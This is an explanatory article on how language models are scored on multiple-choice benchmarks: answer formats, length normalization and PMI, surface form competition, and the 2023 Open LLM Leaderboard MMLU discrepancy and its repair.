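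A model can give the wrong letter because it chose the wrong answer or because it failed to match its chosen answer to the right letter. If this matching, called symbol binding, is weak, the model may also favor a particular letter or position. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found this preference even after fine-tuning.

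### The same questions in both formats

Format can also change the result of an experiment on a single model. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (November 2026) examined quantization, which stores a model's weights as less precise numbers to save memory. It tested each of eight instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

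Every version answered the same questions in the cloze and lettered formats. They included 1,000 questions from ARC-Easy and 2,000 from HaluEval, which pairs a correct answer with a false one. They also included 1,000 from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In the lettered format, the researchers listed the options once in their original order and once in reverse.

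Some models answered almost entirely by position, even before quantization. HaluEval's original order always puts the correct answer first. With letters, SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in reverse, compared with 47.6% in the cloze format. On ARC-Easy, however, four of the eight models scored higher with letters than in the cloze format, while three fell to chance.

The measured effect of quantization depended heavily on the scoring method. These are the changes in SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on HaluEval when the researchers reduced its precision from 16 to 4 bits:

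| Scoring method | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, average log-probability per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, summed log-probability | +0.8 |
| Lettered, original order | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 |

All of these changes except the 0.8-point one are statistically significant, so an evaluator could have reported that quantization improved the model, damaged it, or made no clear difference.

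The researchers then compared 64 such changes across models, precisions and question sets, excluding TruthfulQA. The changes in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.10. The researchers estimated that random noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.77. Part of the disagreement came from the position of the options, because 4-bit quantization changed how often each of the eight models chose the first one. But when they rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position, the correlation was still only 0.13.

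No independent measurement shows which format captured the true effect. For models of this size, the researchers recommend the cloze format, partly because the order of the options can't influence it. They tested only one lettered template and no model above 1.7 billion parameters, so the disagreement may be smaller in larger models. They also recommend reporting cloze results under more than one normalization, because switching between a sum and an average changed SmolLM2-1.7B's result by nine points.

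## How are answers of different lengths compared?

The cloze and hybrid formats score the options' full texts, which often differ in length. Each additional token usually lowers an option's probability, so short options usually have an advantage unrelated to correctness. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.5, an option of two tokens has a probability of 0.25, while an option of ten tokens has a probability of about 0.001. A long option can still score higher than a short one if its words are easy to predict, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.35.

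In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B sort texts from Yahoo by topic. Without a correction for length, the model chose short topic names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

The lettered format avoids the problem because each letter is a single token. Evaluators who score the options' texts have to decide whether and how to correct for length.

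### Four scoring rules

Four scoring rules are common. In the formulas below, L is an option's log-likelihood given the question, L₀ is its log-likelihood without the question, m is its number of tokens and b is its number of bytes. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

| Rule | Score | Where evaluators use it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | L | The harness's `acc` |
| Per token | L / m | GPT-3 on most tasks |
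| Per byte | L / b | The harness's `acc_norm` |
| PMI | L − L₀ | GPT-3 on ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE |

Computers store text in bytes. An unaccented English letter takes up one byte, so dividing by the number of characters, as some evaluators do, gives almost the same result in English as dividing by bytes.

Comparing the raw sums of token log-probabilities selects the option that the model would be most likely to write next. This works well when the options are about equally long or when the exact wording matters.

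The per-token rule assumes the best answer has the most predictable tokens on average. Averaging log-probabilities amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, so an option with an average of −1.1 has a typical token probability of 0.33. This number is harder to interpret than the raw sum. As *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) points out, it is not the probability of any event.

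The per-byte rule makes a similar assumption but measures length in a unit that is the same for every model. EleutherAI chose it for the harness because they wanted every task to be independent of the tokenizer. Under the per-token rule, two models could assign the same probability to every possible text and still get different scores because one splits the text into more tokens.

PMI normalization assumes that the correct answer is the one whose probability rises most when the model is given the question. It compares each option's probability with and without the question, so a rare phrase can score higher than a common one. The other three rules need only the log-probabilities from the original run and a count of tokens or bytes. PMI also needs L₀, which requires an extra run of the model.

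The GPT-3 paper used PMI on three benchmarks because it improved the results. EleutherAI notes that the paper gave no other reason for choosing those three.

### One question, four different answers

The rules can disagree completely. In this invented example, each of them chooses a different option:

| | Tokens | Bytes | L | L₀ | Per token | Per byte | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 4 | **−3** | −5 | −3.00 | −0.75 | 2 |
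| Option 2 | 4 | 20 | −8 | −14 | −2.00 | **−0.40** | 6 |
| Option 3 | 10 | 20 | −11 | −16 | **−1.10** | −0.55 | 5 |
| Option 4 | 4 | 10 | −9 | −19 | −2.25 | −0.90 | **10** |

Option 1 is a single short word and wins on the raw sum. It has the highest probability of the four, about 0.05.

Options 2 and 3 are both 20 bytes long, but the tokenizer splits option 3 into ten tokens, as it might with an unusual chemical name. The later tokens of such a name are easy to predict from the first few, which raises the average log-likelihood per token. Option 3 therefore wins when scores are divided by token count. When they are divided by byte count, option 2 wins, because both options are divided by 20 and option 2 has the higher total log-likelihood.

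Another tokenizer might split option 3 into only five tokens. If its log-likelihood stayed at −11, its per-token score would fall to −2.20, and option 2 would win under that rule too. The per-byte scores would not change.

Option 4 is improbable even with the question, but it is much less probable without it. Including the question multiplies option 4's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and option 1's by about 7. Under PMI, this large increase is strong evidence for option 4.

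If option 1 is correct, the model gets the point under `acc` but not under `acc_norm`. If option 2 is correct, it gets the point only under `acc_norm`. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases.

### Why dividing by length can favor long answers

An average is a fair correction only if every token of an option is about equally hard to predict. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that this is often untrue. The first token is usually the hardest because the answer could begin in many ways, while later tokens follow from earlier ones. After "Business &", for example, "Finance" is almost certain. When the researchers switched to per-token scores on the Yahoo texts, the model stopped favoring short topic names but chose "Business & Finance" too often.

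A simple calculation shows how the same options can look too long under one rule and too short under another. Suppose that the first token of every option has a log-probability of −4 and each later token has −1:

| Tokens in the option | Raw sum | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4.0 |
| 2 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | −8 | −1.6 |

When options differ only in length, summing their token log-probabilities favors the shortest option, while averaging them favors the longest. Averaging spreads the first token's negative log-probability over more tokens, so a long option gains even if its extra words add no useful information.

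*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) shows that dividing an answer's log-likelihood by its length often over-corrects, replacing a bias toward short answers with one toward long answers. How biased each scoring rule is depends on the distribution of lengths among the options, so a rule can suit one benchmark but not another.

Oostermeijer proposes a different rule, Bayesian accuracy. It starts with a prior, the probabilities assigned to possible answer lengths before considering the evidence. It then computes each option's posterior, its probability after taking the evidence into account. This makes explicit the assumption about length that is left implicit when dividing by length.

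The aim is to remove linear length effects, in which each additional token lowers the score by the same amount on average. In the table above, that amount is 1. Adding it back for each token would give all three options a score of −3, so length would no longer affect the choice.

Bayesian accuracy needs no additional runs of the model. It consistently had less length bias than the raw sum or the length-normalized score across the benchmarks and few-shot settings that Oostermeijer tested. Less length bias does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a biased rule can score well on a benchmark whose correct answers have the length it favors.

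Another solution is to also score the end of the answer. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* describes software that tests language models on addition. An early version used per-token averages to compare answers such as 2 and 20. The current version adds a line break to every answer and sums the log-probabilities. Each score is then the log-probability that the model writes the answer and stops, whereas the probability of "2" without a line break also includes every text that continues to "20".

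Adding an end marker works well for numbers, but it would help less with options that are whole sentences. A particular twelve-word sentence has a low probability even with an end marker, because the model could have written so many others.

### When several wordings compete

Two options of equal length can still have unequal chances of being chosen if one uses unusual words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example from the benchmark CommonsenseQA. The question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle".

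"Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a model that doesn't see the options is more likely to write "bathtub". The probability that goes to "bathtub" is not available for "whirlpool bath", which can then lose to "puddle" even if the model gives most of its probability to some kind of bath. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where a surface form is one way of expressing a meaning.

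Another example is a question about which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 gives a higher score to "USA" than to "Canada", but if the evaluator replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher score.

PMI is meant to correct for this. "Whirlpool bath" is rare with or without the question, so subtracting L₀ removes much of the penalty for its rarity. The formula can also be read in the other direction. By Bayes' theorem,

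log P(option | question) − log P(option) = log P(question | option) − log P(question)

The last term is the same for every option, so PMI selects the option that makes the question most probable. "Bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" could both score well on this measure, because neither takes probability away from the other.

L₀ is difficult to estimate in practice. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave erratic probabilities for answers with no context, since the models had not learned to predict isolated fragments. They therefore kept a short string as context to indicate the type of task, such as "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA and "because" for sentences about causes. They call this version domain-conditional PMI.

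They compared it with the raw sum and the per-token rule on 16 test sets, without solved examples. PMI had the best or joint best score on most of the test sets for every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The following results, in percent, are for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Benchmark | Raw sum | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
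| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI gained almost 25 points over the raw sum on OpenBookQA but came last on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because of how the benchmarks were made. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases about science, which are probable even without the question, and PMI removes this advantage. HellaSwag's wrong endings come from a language model and often fit the topic but sound strange. Checking whether an ending is natural English can therefore identify many of them, but subtracting L₀ discards that information.

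Results on HellaSwag also show that dividing by length can be very useful, despite its weak theoretical basis. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this may be because common tokenizers build vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in an option roughly indicates how improbable it is without the question. Dividing by length would then partly correct for that improbability, as PMI does, though it divides by the estimate instead of subtracting it.

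### Does competition explain the gains from PMI?

A higher score under PMI doesn't prove that surface form competition caused the lower one. Holtzman and colleagues tested the explanation on COPA, a benchmark of causes and effects. One question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. GPT-3 scored the first, incorrect answer higher under the raw sum.

The researchers reversed the sentences, giving the model "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so" and scoring "the bar closed" after each. The scored text is identical for both options, which removes the competition between wordings. GPT-3 now preferred 3 AM. The researchers also tried "3:30 AM", an equally good answer. In the original order, its log-likelihood was about −20, compared with −16 for "3 AM". In the reversed order, the log-likelihood of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

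These examples show that wording can distort a comparison. Results for the whole benchmark give mixed support to Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition was the main reason for the lower scores under the other rules. Reversing the sentences raised raw-sum accuracy for four of the eight model sizes, made no difference for one, and lowered it for three, including the two largest.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to put an upper bound on how much competition between wordings could matter. Nobody can list every synonym of every option, but anyone can easily add up the probabilities of the options themselves, and competing wordings can have at most the remaining probability.

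Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other texts. Even if synonyms of "puddle" had all of that 0.10, the total for that meaning would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be chosen. In general, competition can't change the choice if the remaining probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

An evaluator can reduce the remainder by listing the options in the prompt and adding solved examples. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. With lettered options and one solved example, every model assigned almost all the probability to the listed letters. For instruction-tuned models, two examples were enough to rule out an effect of competition on at least 95% of the questions.

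Whether accuracy also rose depended on the model, though it should have risen if competition were the main cause of errors. On MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and the total probability of the options was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, and −0.84 for Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. Curie and Meta's base model OPT 30B were most accurate with the prompts that led them to put the least probability on the options.

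A further test separated the effects of the question and the list of options. When the prompt contained neither, the options of an MMLU question had a total probability of about zero. Listing the options without the question raised this total to 67% on average, but accuracy stayed close to chance. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and the total probability by only 3 points. Listing the options can therefore raise the probability a model gives them without helping it pick the correct one.

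Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered it for the strongest models, FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They point out that PMI introduces competition between questions. An option that answers many questions, as "water" might in a science test, has a high probability even without a question, so PMI lowers its score even when it is correct.

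They advised hiding the options from base models and normalizing the scores, but showing lettered options to instruction-tuned models without normalizing. The advice for base models fits the models of that time better than later ones. Mistral-7B, for example, did much better on ARC-Challenge when it was shown lettered options.

### When the correct answer is the short one

The effect of a length correction also depends on whether the correct option is shorter or longer than the wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure can hide this. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They used GPT-4o to write short and long versions of the options for questions about photographs of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food. This let them make the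 correct description shorter or longer than the three wrong ones in each question.

Every model they tested favored long options, the opposite of the usual bias of the raw sum. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 64.9% of the birds when all descriptions were long and did not name the species. It scored 26.6% when only the correct description was short and 93.4% when only the correct description was long. The researchers then tried two corrections:

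| Scoring | Correct answer shorter | Correct answer longer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.6% | 93.4% | |
| PMI | 46.5% | 74.5% | +0.5 points |
| Per token | 41.9% | 85.8% | +3.9 points |

Both corrections, PMI and the per-token rule, raised accuracy when the correct answer was short and lowered it when it was long. The same was true of the dog photographs, and of both sets when the descriptions included the names. Averaged over the two conditions, PMI changed accuracy by −2.0 to +0.5 points, and the per-token rule raised it by 0.8 to 4.7 points. PMI moved the two scores by about 19 points in opposite directions, so an evaluator who looked only at its average might conclude that it had almost no effect.

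Dividing by token count can't fully explain the per-token result. Log-probabilities are negative, so dividing by a larger number brings a score closer to zero. This can only help longer options relative to shorter ones, so it can't make a short option win if it was scoring below a longer one. One possible additional cause is that the uncorrected scores came from the answer letters and the corrected ones from the options' texts.

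*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* examines a broader problem: features of the options can influence a model's choice more than the question does. It finds that both raw and length-normalized log-likelihoods are vulnerable to superficial features of the options. It proposes a score called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, which, like PMI, is meant to isolate the effect of the question.

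Evaluators still choose the rule separately for each benchmark. Under the OLMES standard, *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divides by the number of characters on ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA and SIQA. It uses PMI on ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, with "Answer:" as the prompt for L₀. These choices largely match where each rule did well in 2021. For BLiMP, which tests grammar by comparing whole sentences, the paper uses the raw sum.

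Even on one benchmark, the best rule can depend on how a model was trained. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of fine-tuning very small models, often got better results per character than per token on HellaSwag and PIQA. But models that the researchers had fine-tuned to produce the answer's label often did better per token. As a guide to progress during training, dividing by characters had only a slight advantage in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*

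## Why did the Open LLM Leaderboard disagree with published MMLU scores in 2023?

By June 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had noticed that it gave LLaMA-65B an MMLU score of 48.8%, while Meta's paper reported more than 63%. Both evaluations used the same questions with five solved examples, and both compared log-likelihoods. But Meta compared the probabilities of the answer letters, while the harness that ran the leaderboard's tests compared the probabilities of longer strings.

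### A new model in first place

Hugging Face created the leaderboard to make scores comparable. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, one of its teams had tried to reproduce published results and found it nearly impossible. Papers and announcements gave scores without the code used to produce them, and most used prompts or settings that suited the developer's own model. The team decided to test every model the same way, with the same questions in the same order.

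The first version of the leaderboard used four benchmarks from the harness: ARC with 25 solved examples, HellaSwag with 10, MMLU with 5, and TruthfulQA with none. Each model's overall score was the average of its four benchmark scores.

The leaderboard was online by 29 May 2023, when the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi announced that its new model, Falcon-40B, had taken first place. Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B*, an entry in a database of AI models, dates the model's release to 25 May. In *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023), TII presented the ranking as independent verification that Falcon-40B was better than LLaMA-65B and other open models.

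In *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, a comparison of models' reasoning dated 26 May 2023, Yao Fu's group instead described LLaMA-65B as the strongest open model so far. They placed it close to code-davinci-002, the base model of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family.

### Users look for the cause

Analytics India Magazine's *LLM Leaderboard Gone Wrong?* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raised concerns about the leaderboard and the promotion of Falcon over LLaMA. On 8 June, Fu reported that LLaMA did better than Falcon on MMLU without special prompting.

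Users discussed LLaMA's low score in a thread on the leaderboard's forum called *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. One participant suspected the prompts, because the LLaMA paper mentions custom prompts but does not disclose them. Another suspected that Meta had not disclosed its settings for random sampling, but these can't explain the gap because log-likelihood scoring doesn't draw any random tokens. A third had roughly reproduced the published score with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), Stanford's public evaluation software.

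The person who had implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper then posted the prompt, which used an ordinary format with lettered answer choices, and warned that repeated runs could differ slightly. The score also depended on the model's context length, because five examples and a long question sometimes exceeded it, and the software then cut text from the beginning of the prompt.

A harness developer explained the main difference using the evaluator's sample question, which asks for the degree of a field extension. The correct option is B, whose text is "4". Meta's evaluation treated "B" as the correct string, while the harness treated "4" as correct. The developer said the harness's choice was closer to usual practice in language research.

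Participants also debated whether the difference mattered. One argued that every model on the leaderboard received the same prompt, so the scores would still show which models were better. The harness developer agreed that the choice shouldn't matter, and added that if it did, it would be "a condemnation of our eval benchmarks."

### A fault that affected LLaMA models

In another thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a participant reported that a separate tokenization fault in the leaderboard's version of the harness lowered LLaMA models' scores. The participant said a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA and the models built on it by about five points on average, and expected LLaMA-65B to score 63.7% on MMLU with that version, higher than Falcon-40B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B.

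The fault was in how the harness encoded the prompt and the answer, and the participant found it strange that only LLaMA models were affected. A likely reason is that LLaMA's tokenizer adds a space to the start of any text. A program that tokenizes the answer separately can therefore put an extra space after the prompt, which would lower the answer's probability.

One participant in this thread reported that Fu's code gave LLaMA-65B about 63% and Falcon-40B only 49%. Hugging Face's staff objected that the code did not follow the original MMLU procedure, because it had the models generate their answers instead of comparing the options' log-likelihoods. But generation alone can't explain such a low score for Falcon-40B, because HELM also grades generated answers and Falcon-40B scored 57.1% with it.

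### Three programs, one question

Later that month, Hugging Face published its own investigation after consulting people from the LLaMA and Falcon teams. It tested eight base models with three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators, HELM, and the harness as of January 2023, which had produced the leaderboard's first scores. Meta's team had adapted the original code for the LLaMA paper.

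One MMLU question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer, A, is that it damaged support for the American economic model. The wrong options are that it caused anger at the United States for exaggerating the crisis (B), increased support for American leadership under President Obama (C), and reduced global use of the dollar (D). The programs presented and graded this question as follows:

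| | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line names the subject | Yes | Yes, with an extra space | No |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
| The model gets the point if | "A" is more probable than "B", "C" and "D" | It writes "A" | The full answer for A is the most probable of the four |

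In the earlier glucose example, where "A" was the most probable letter but "The" was even more probable, the original code would mark the answer correct and HELM would not. In the harness, the result depends on the log-likelihoods of the four full answers, so the model can fail even if it gives "A" a higher probability than any other letter.

Answer length can also affect the harness's result. In this question, the correct option has 12 words and D has 8, so a raw sum of log-probabilities could favor D. The effect is probably smaller than in the cloze format, because the model can copy the options from the prompt, which makes most of their words easy to predict. Hugging Face says the harness can divide the sum by the number of tokens, but doesn't say whether this was done for the comparison.

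Hugging Face says the harness scores a letter followed by the option's text, but Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, say it scores the text alone, which is the hybrid format. The developer's example in the forum supports their account, because the correct string is "4" and not "B. 4".

The old harness probably scored the options' texts without their letters, and the size of LLaMA-65B's drop in score also supports this. If the scored string had begun with "A.", a capable model could have copied the rest of the option from the prompt. Those words would have had probabilities close to 1, so the total would have depended mostly on the letter, and strong models should have scored about the same on the harness as with the original code.

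### The results for eight models

The table gives Hugging Face's results in percent, sorted by score with the original code, highest first. The last column is the harness score minus the original-code score, in percentage points.

| Model | HELM | Harness | Original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 | −3.1 |
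| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 | −0.9 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 | +9.6 |

The models' scores ranged over 38 points with the original code but only 19 with the harness. The three weakest models scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter, and 33% to 35% when the harness scored the options' texts. They evidently had some relevant knowledge but could not connect an answer with its letter. The strongest models could already make that connection, so their scores fell when the wording and length of the options also affected the result.

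The harness also changed the models' order. Falcon-40B scored 3.9 points higher than LLaMA-65B on the harness, but 6.6 points lower on HELM and 7.8 points lower with the original code. On HELM and the original code, it also scored lower than the smaller LLaMA-30B. Giving every model the same prompt was therefore not enough to preserve their relative order, contrary to the forum participant's assumption.

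The discrepancy also affected the leaderboard's overall ranking, because MMLU made up a quarter of each model's average. Replacing the harness's MMLU score with the one from the original code adds 3.7 points to LLaMA-65B's average but only 0.8 points to Falcon-40B's, which would eliminate any Falcon-40B lead of less than 2.9 points.

HELM's scores were within 2.4 points of the original code's for every model, which suggests that after five solved examples, even these base models usually wrote a letter. HELM's grading is stricter because the correct letter must be the most probable token in the entire vocabulary, whereas the original code compares only the four letters. On an identical prompt, HELM could therefore never give a model a higher score than the original code. It did give some models higher scores, which must have another cause, such as the added word "Question:" or a different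 order of the solved examples.

Hugging Face considered choosing the program with the highest average score, to bring out as much of the models' ability as possible. It identified the original code as that program, but in its own table HELM is slightly ahead, with an average of 42.6% against 42.3% for the original code and 40.2% for the harness. Without the two Falcon models, the original code leads by 42.9% to 42.7%. The average is also a poor guide for individual models, since three of the eight scored highest with the harness.

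### The scored string or the tokenization fault?

Hugging Face's comparison does not separate the effect of scoring full answers from that of the tokenization fault. It isn't clear whether the fault affected these results, because Hugging Face tested a different version of the harness from the one the forum participant had identified as faulty.

There is good evidence that the choice of string mattered. A forum participant reported that a rewritten MMLU task, which matched the original procedure, gave LLaMA-13B 46.9%, the same as in Meta's paper. The old task had given it 37.7%. Later MMLU tests by Biderman and colleagues, with a newer version of the harness, fit the same pattern. Scoring answer texts instead of letters lowered scores for the strong models and slightly raised them for the weakest.

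Other results suggest that something also affected LLaMA in particular. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B scored within three points of each other with the original code, so their scores should have had about equally far to fall. But with the harness, LLaMA-30B scored 12.7 points lower and Falcon-40B only 3.1 points lower. A tokenization fault that affects only LLaMA models would produce such a difference, although the two models could also differ in how well they handle the hybrid format. The format and a tokenization fault probably both lowered LLaMA-65B's score, but these results don't show how much each contributed.

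### Repairing the leaderboard

While Hugging Face was writing up its investigation, contributors to the harness rewrote the MMLU task to match the original code. Hugging Face then tested all the models again and updated the leaderboard. A participant in the discussion of LLaMA's scores reported that the results looked normal after the developers merged two changes, one of which fixed the tokenization.

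The repair did not remove every discrepancy. In the forum thread *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, the user win7785 reported a score of 35.6% for LLaMA-7B with the harness version Hugging Face had named, while the leaderboard had shown 38.3%. Hugging Face's staff replied that they were investigating a small discrepancy for LLaMA models. Both tests used the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the 2.7-point gap.

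The new results supported Meta's published score and showed that LLaMA-65B was better than Falcon-40B at answering MMLU questions by letter, though not which model was better overall. Scoring by letter was still not the only valid method for MMLU, since the old method had detected knowledge in weak models that the new one missed.

Comparing scores from different evaluation programs could mislead developers. Hugging Face gave the example of someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with the old harness. They would have got 48.8%, compared it with Meta's published score, and concluded that the training had gone badly wrong.

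### More scoring problems

In November 2023, Hugging Face added three benchmarks to the leaderboard (clefourrier, 2023, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*) and retested more than 2,000 models. WinoGrande is a multiple-choice test in which a model fills a gap in a sentence. The other two benchmarks require written answers. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and in DROP a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages, often by counting or doing arithmetic. The rankings of base models hardly changed.

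But the DROP scores were suspiciously low. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on a measure of how many words their answers shared with the reference answers. In its *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP, Hugging Face traced this to two faults in the scoring.

The first fault was in how the scoring code handled numbers. If the correct answer was 10, a model might write "10", followed by a blank line and the word "Passage". The code converted the reference answer to "10.0" but treated the model's number and the next word as a single item because only a line break separated them, so it failed to match the correct answer.

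The second fault was that the harness ended each answer at the first full stop. It cut 12.25 down to 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. Good models also lost points because they followed the pattern of the solved examples and began a new passage after a correct answer. The harness counted this extra text, up to its first full stop, as part of the answer.

Following the original code more closely had fixed the MMLU scores, but it could not fix DROP because the harness already followed the official DROP code strictly. Hugging Face estimated that a correction would require new answers for more than half of the examples, and removed DROP about three weeks after adding it. GSM8K had a similar problem because the harness ended an answer at a colon, which lowered the scores of many models that wrote long explanations. Some of these models scored zero, although they later did well on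 a harder math benchmark.

The leaderboard's popularity also gave developers a reason to tailor their models to it. Biderman and colleagues report that some fine-tuned their models to match its evaluation format, such as the separators in particular versions of the harness. Such training can raise a model's score without improving the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### The second version and the end of the leaderboard

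Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard with a second version in June 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese LLMs storm Hugging Face's chatbot benchmark leaderboard* reported that Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led its first ranking. By then, Hugging Face had evaluated about 7,400 models.

According to Hugging Face, the old benchmarks had become too easy, and models had reached human baselines on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. Some newer models also seemed to have been trained on test questions or very similar material, and researchers had found errors in MMLU's answers. The new version of the leaderboard therefore dropped all the old benchmarks and replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder and more carefully checked test with ten options per question. The other five new benchmarks covered graduate-level science, long reasoning problems, competition math, instruction following, and a mix of difficult tasks.

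The change also addressed a reproducibility problem. Hugging Face had kept one fixed version of the harness so that it tested all models the same way, but as EleutherAI improved the software, people with newer versions began to get different results from the leaderboard's. For the second version, Hugging Face and EleutherAI checked the tasks by hand, and Hugging Face wrote separate configuration files for the leaderboard. Hugging Face also began developing tests to detect unintended changes in the scores.

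The leaderboard closed in March 2025. On Hugging Face's website, burtenshaw announced its retirement and recommended several specialized rankings that other groups maintained. One user objected that independent developers had lost the place to compare their models with everyone else's. *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team, lists the leaderboard among its archived projects, with more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023.

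## Which other details change the score, and what must a report state?

Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely, even when all of them come from comparing log-likelihoods. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores from Hugging Face's leaderboard, the papers on Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Falcon and OLMo, and Meta's model card for Llama 3. They added scores measured under OLMES, their own standard. Accuracy is in percent, and a question mark means that the choice is undocumented or that the source mixed several approaches.

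| Source | Solved examples | Format | Normalization | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Cloze? | ? | 43.2 | 48.8 | |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | Characters | 45.9 | 49.4 | |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Cloze | Characters? | 45.9 | 49.4 | |
| OLMo paper | 0 | Cloze | PMI | 48.5 | | |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | Characters | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
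| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Lettered | None | 53.7 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | Better of the two | PMI if cloze | 54.2 | 67.3 | 79.3 |

On the leaderboard, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B look about equally good. In Meta's own figures they are 11 points apart.

Solved examples in the prompt account for much of the range in Llama-2-7B's scores. Hugging Face's leaderboard and the Llama 2 paper both used the cloze format and divided each answer's log-likelihood by its length in characters, but the leaderboard used 25 examples and the paper used none. The leaderboard's scores are 7.2 points higher for Llama-2-7B and 10.0 points higher for Llama-2-13B, though other differences in the prompts may contribute. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few examples, since Gu and colleagues measured 52.0% for Llama-2-7B with five examples and the same normalization, close to the leaderboard's 53.1%.

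Normalization adds a few more points. On the same five-example prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 48.4% with the raw sum, 50.2% with per-token normalization, 52.0% with per-character normalization and 54.2% with PMI. It scored 52.6% with letters, so the format hardly matters for this model. For Llama-3-8B, the format explains most of the gap between the two published scores. With five examples, that model scored 79.3% with letters and at most 58.4% in the cloze format under any normalization. The Mistral 7B paper gives too little detail to explain why its figure for Llama-2-7B is the lowest.

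### The choice and order of examples

The order of the examples can matter more than their number. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions, with the same five solved examples in five orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and the original order gave the lowest score. The test covered only one model and 5 of the 120 possible orders. The settings include greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the model probably wrote its answers rather than having the options scored by log-likelihood.

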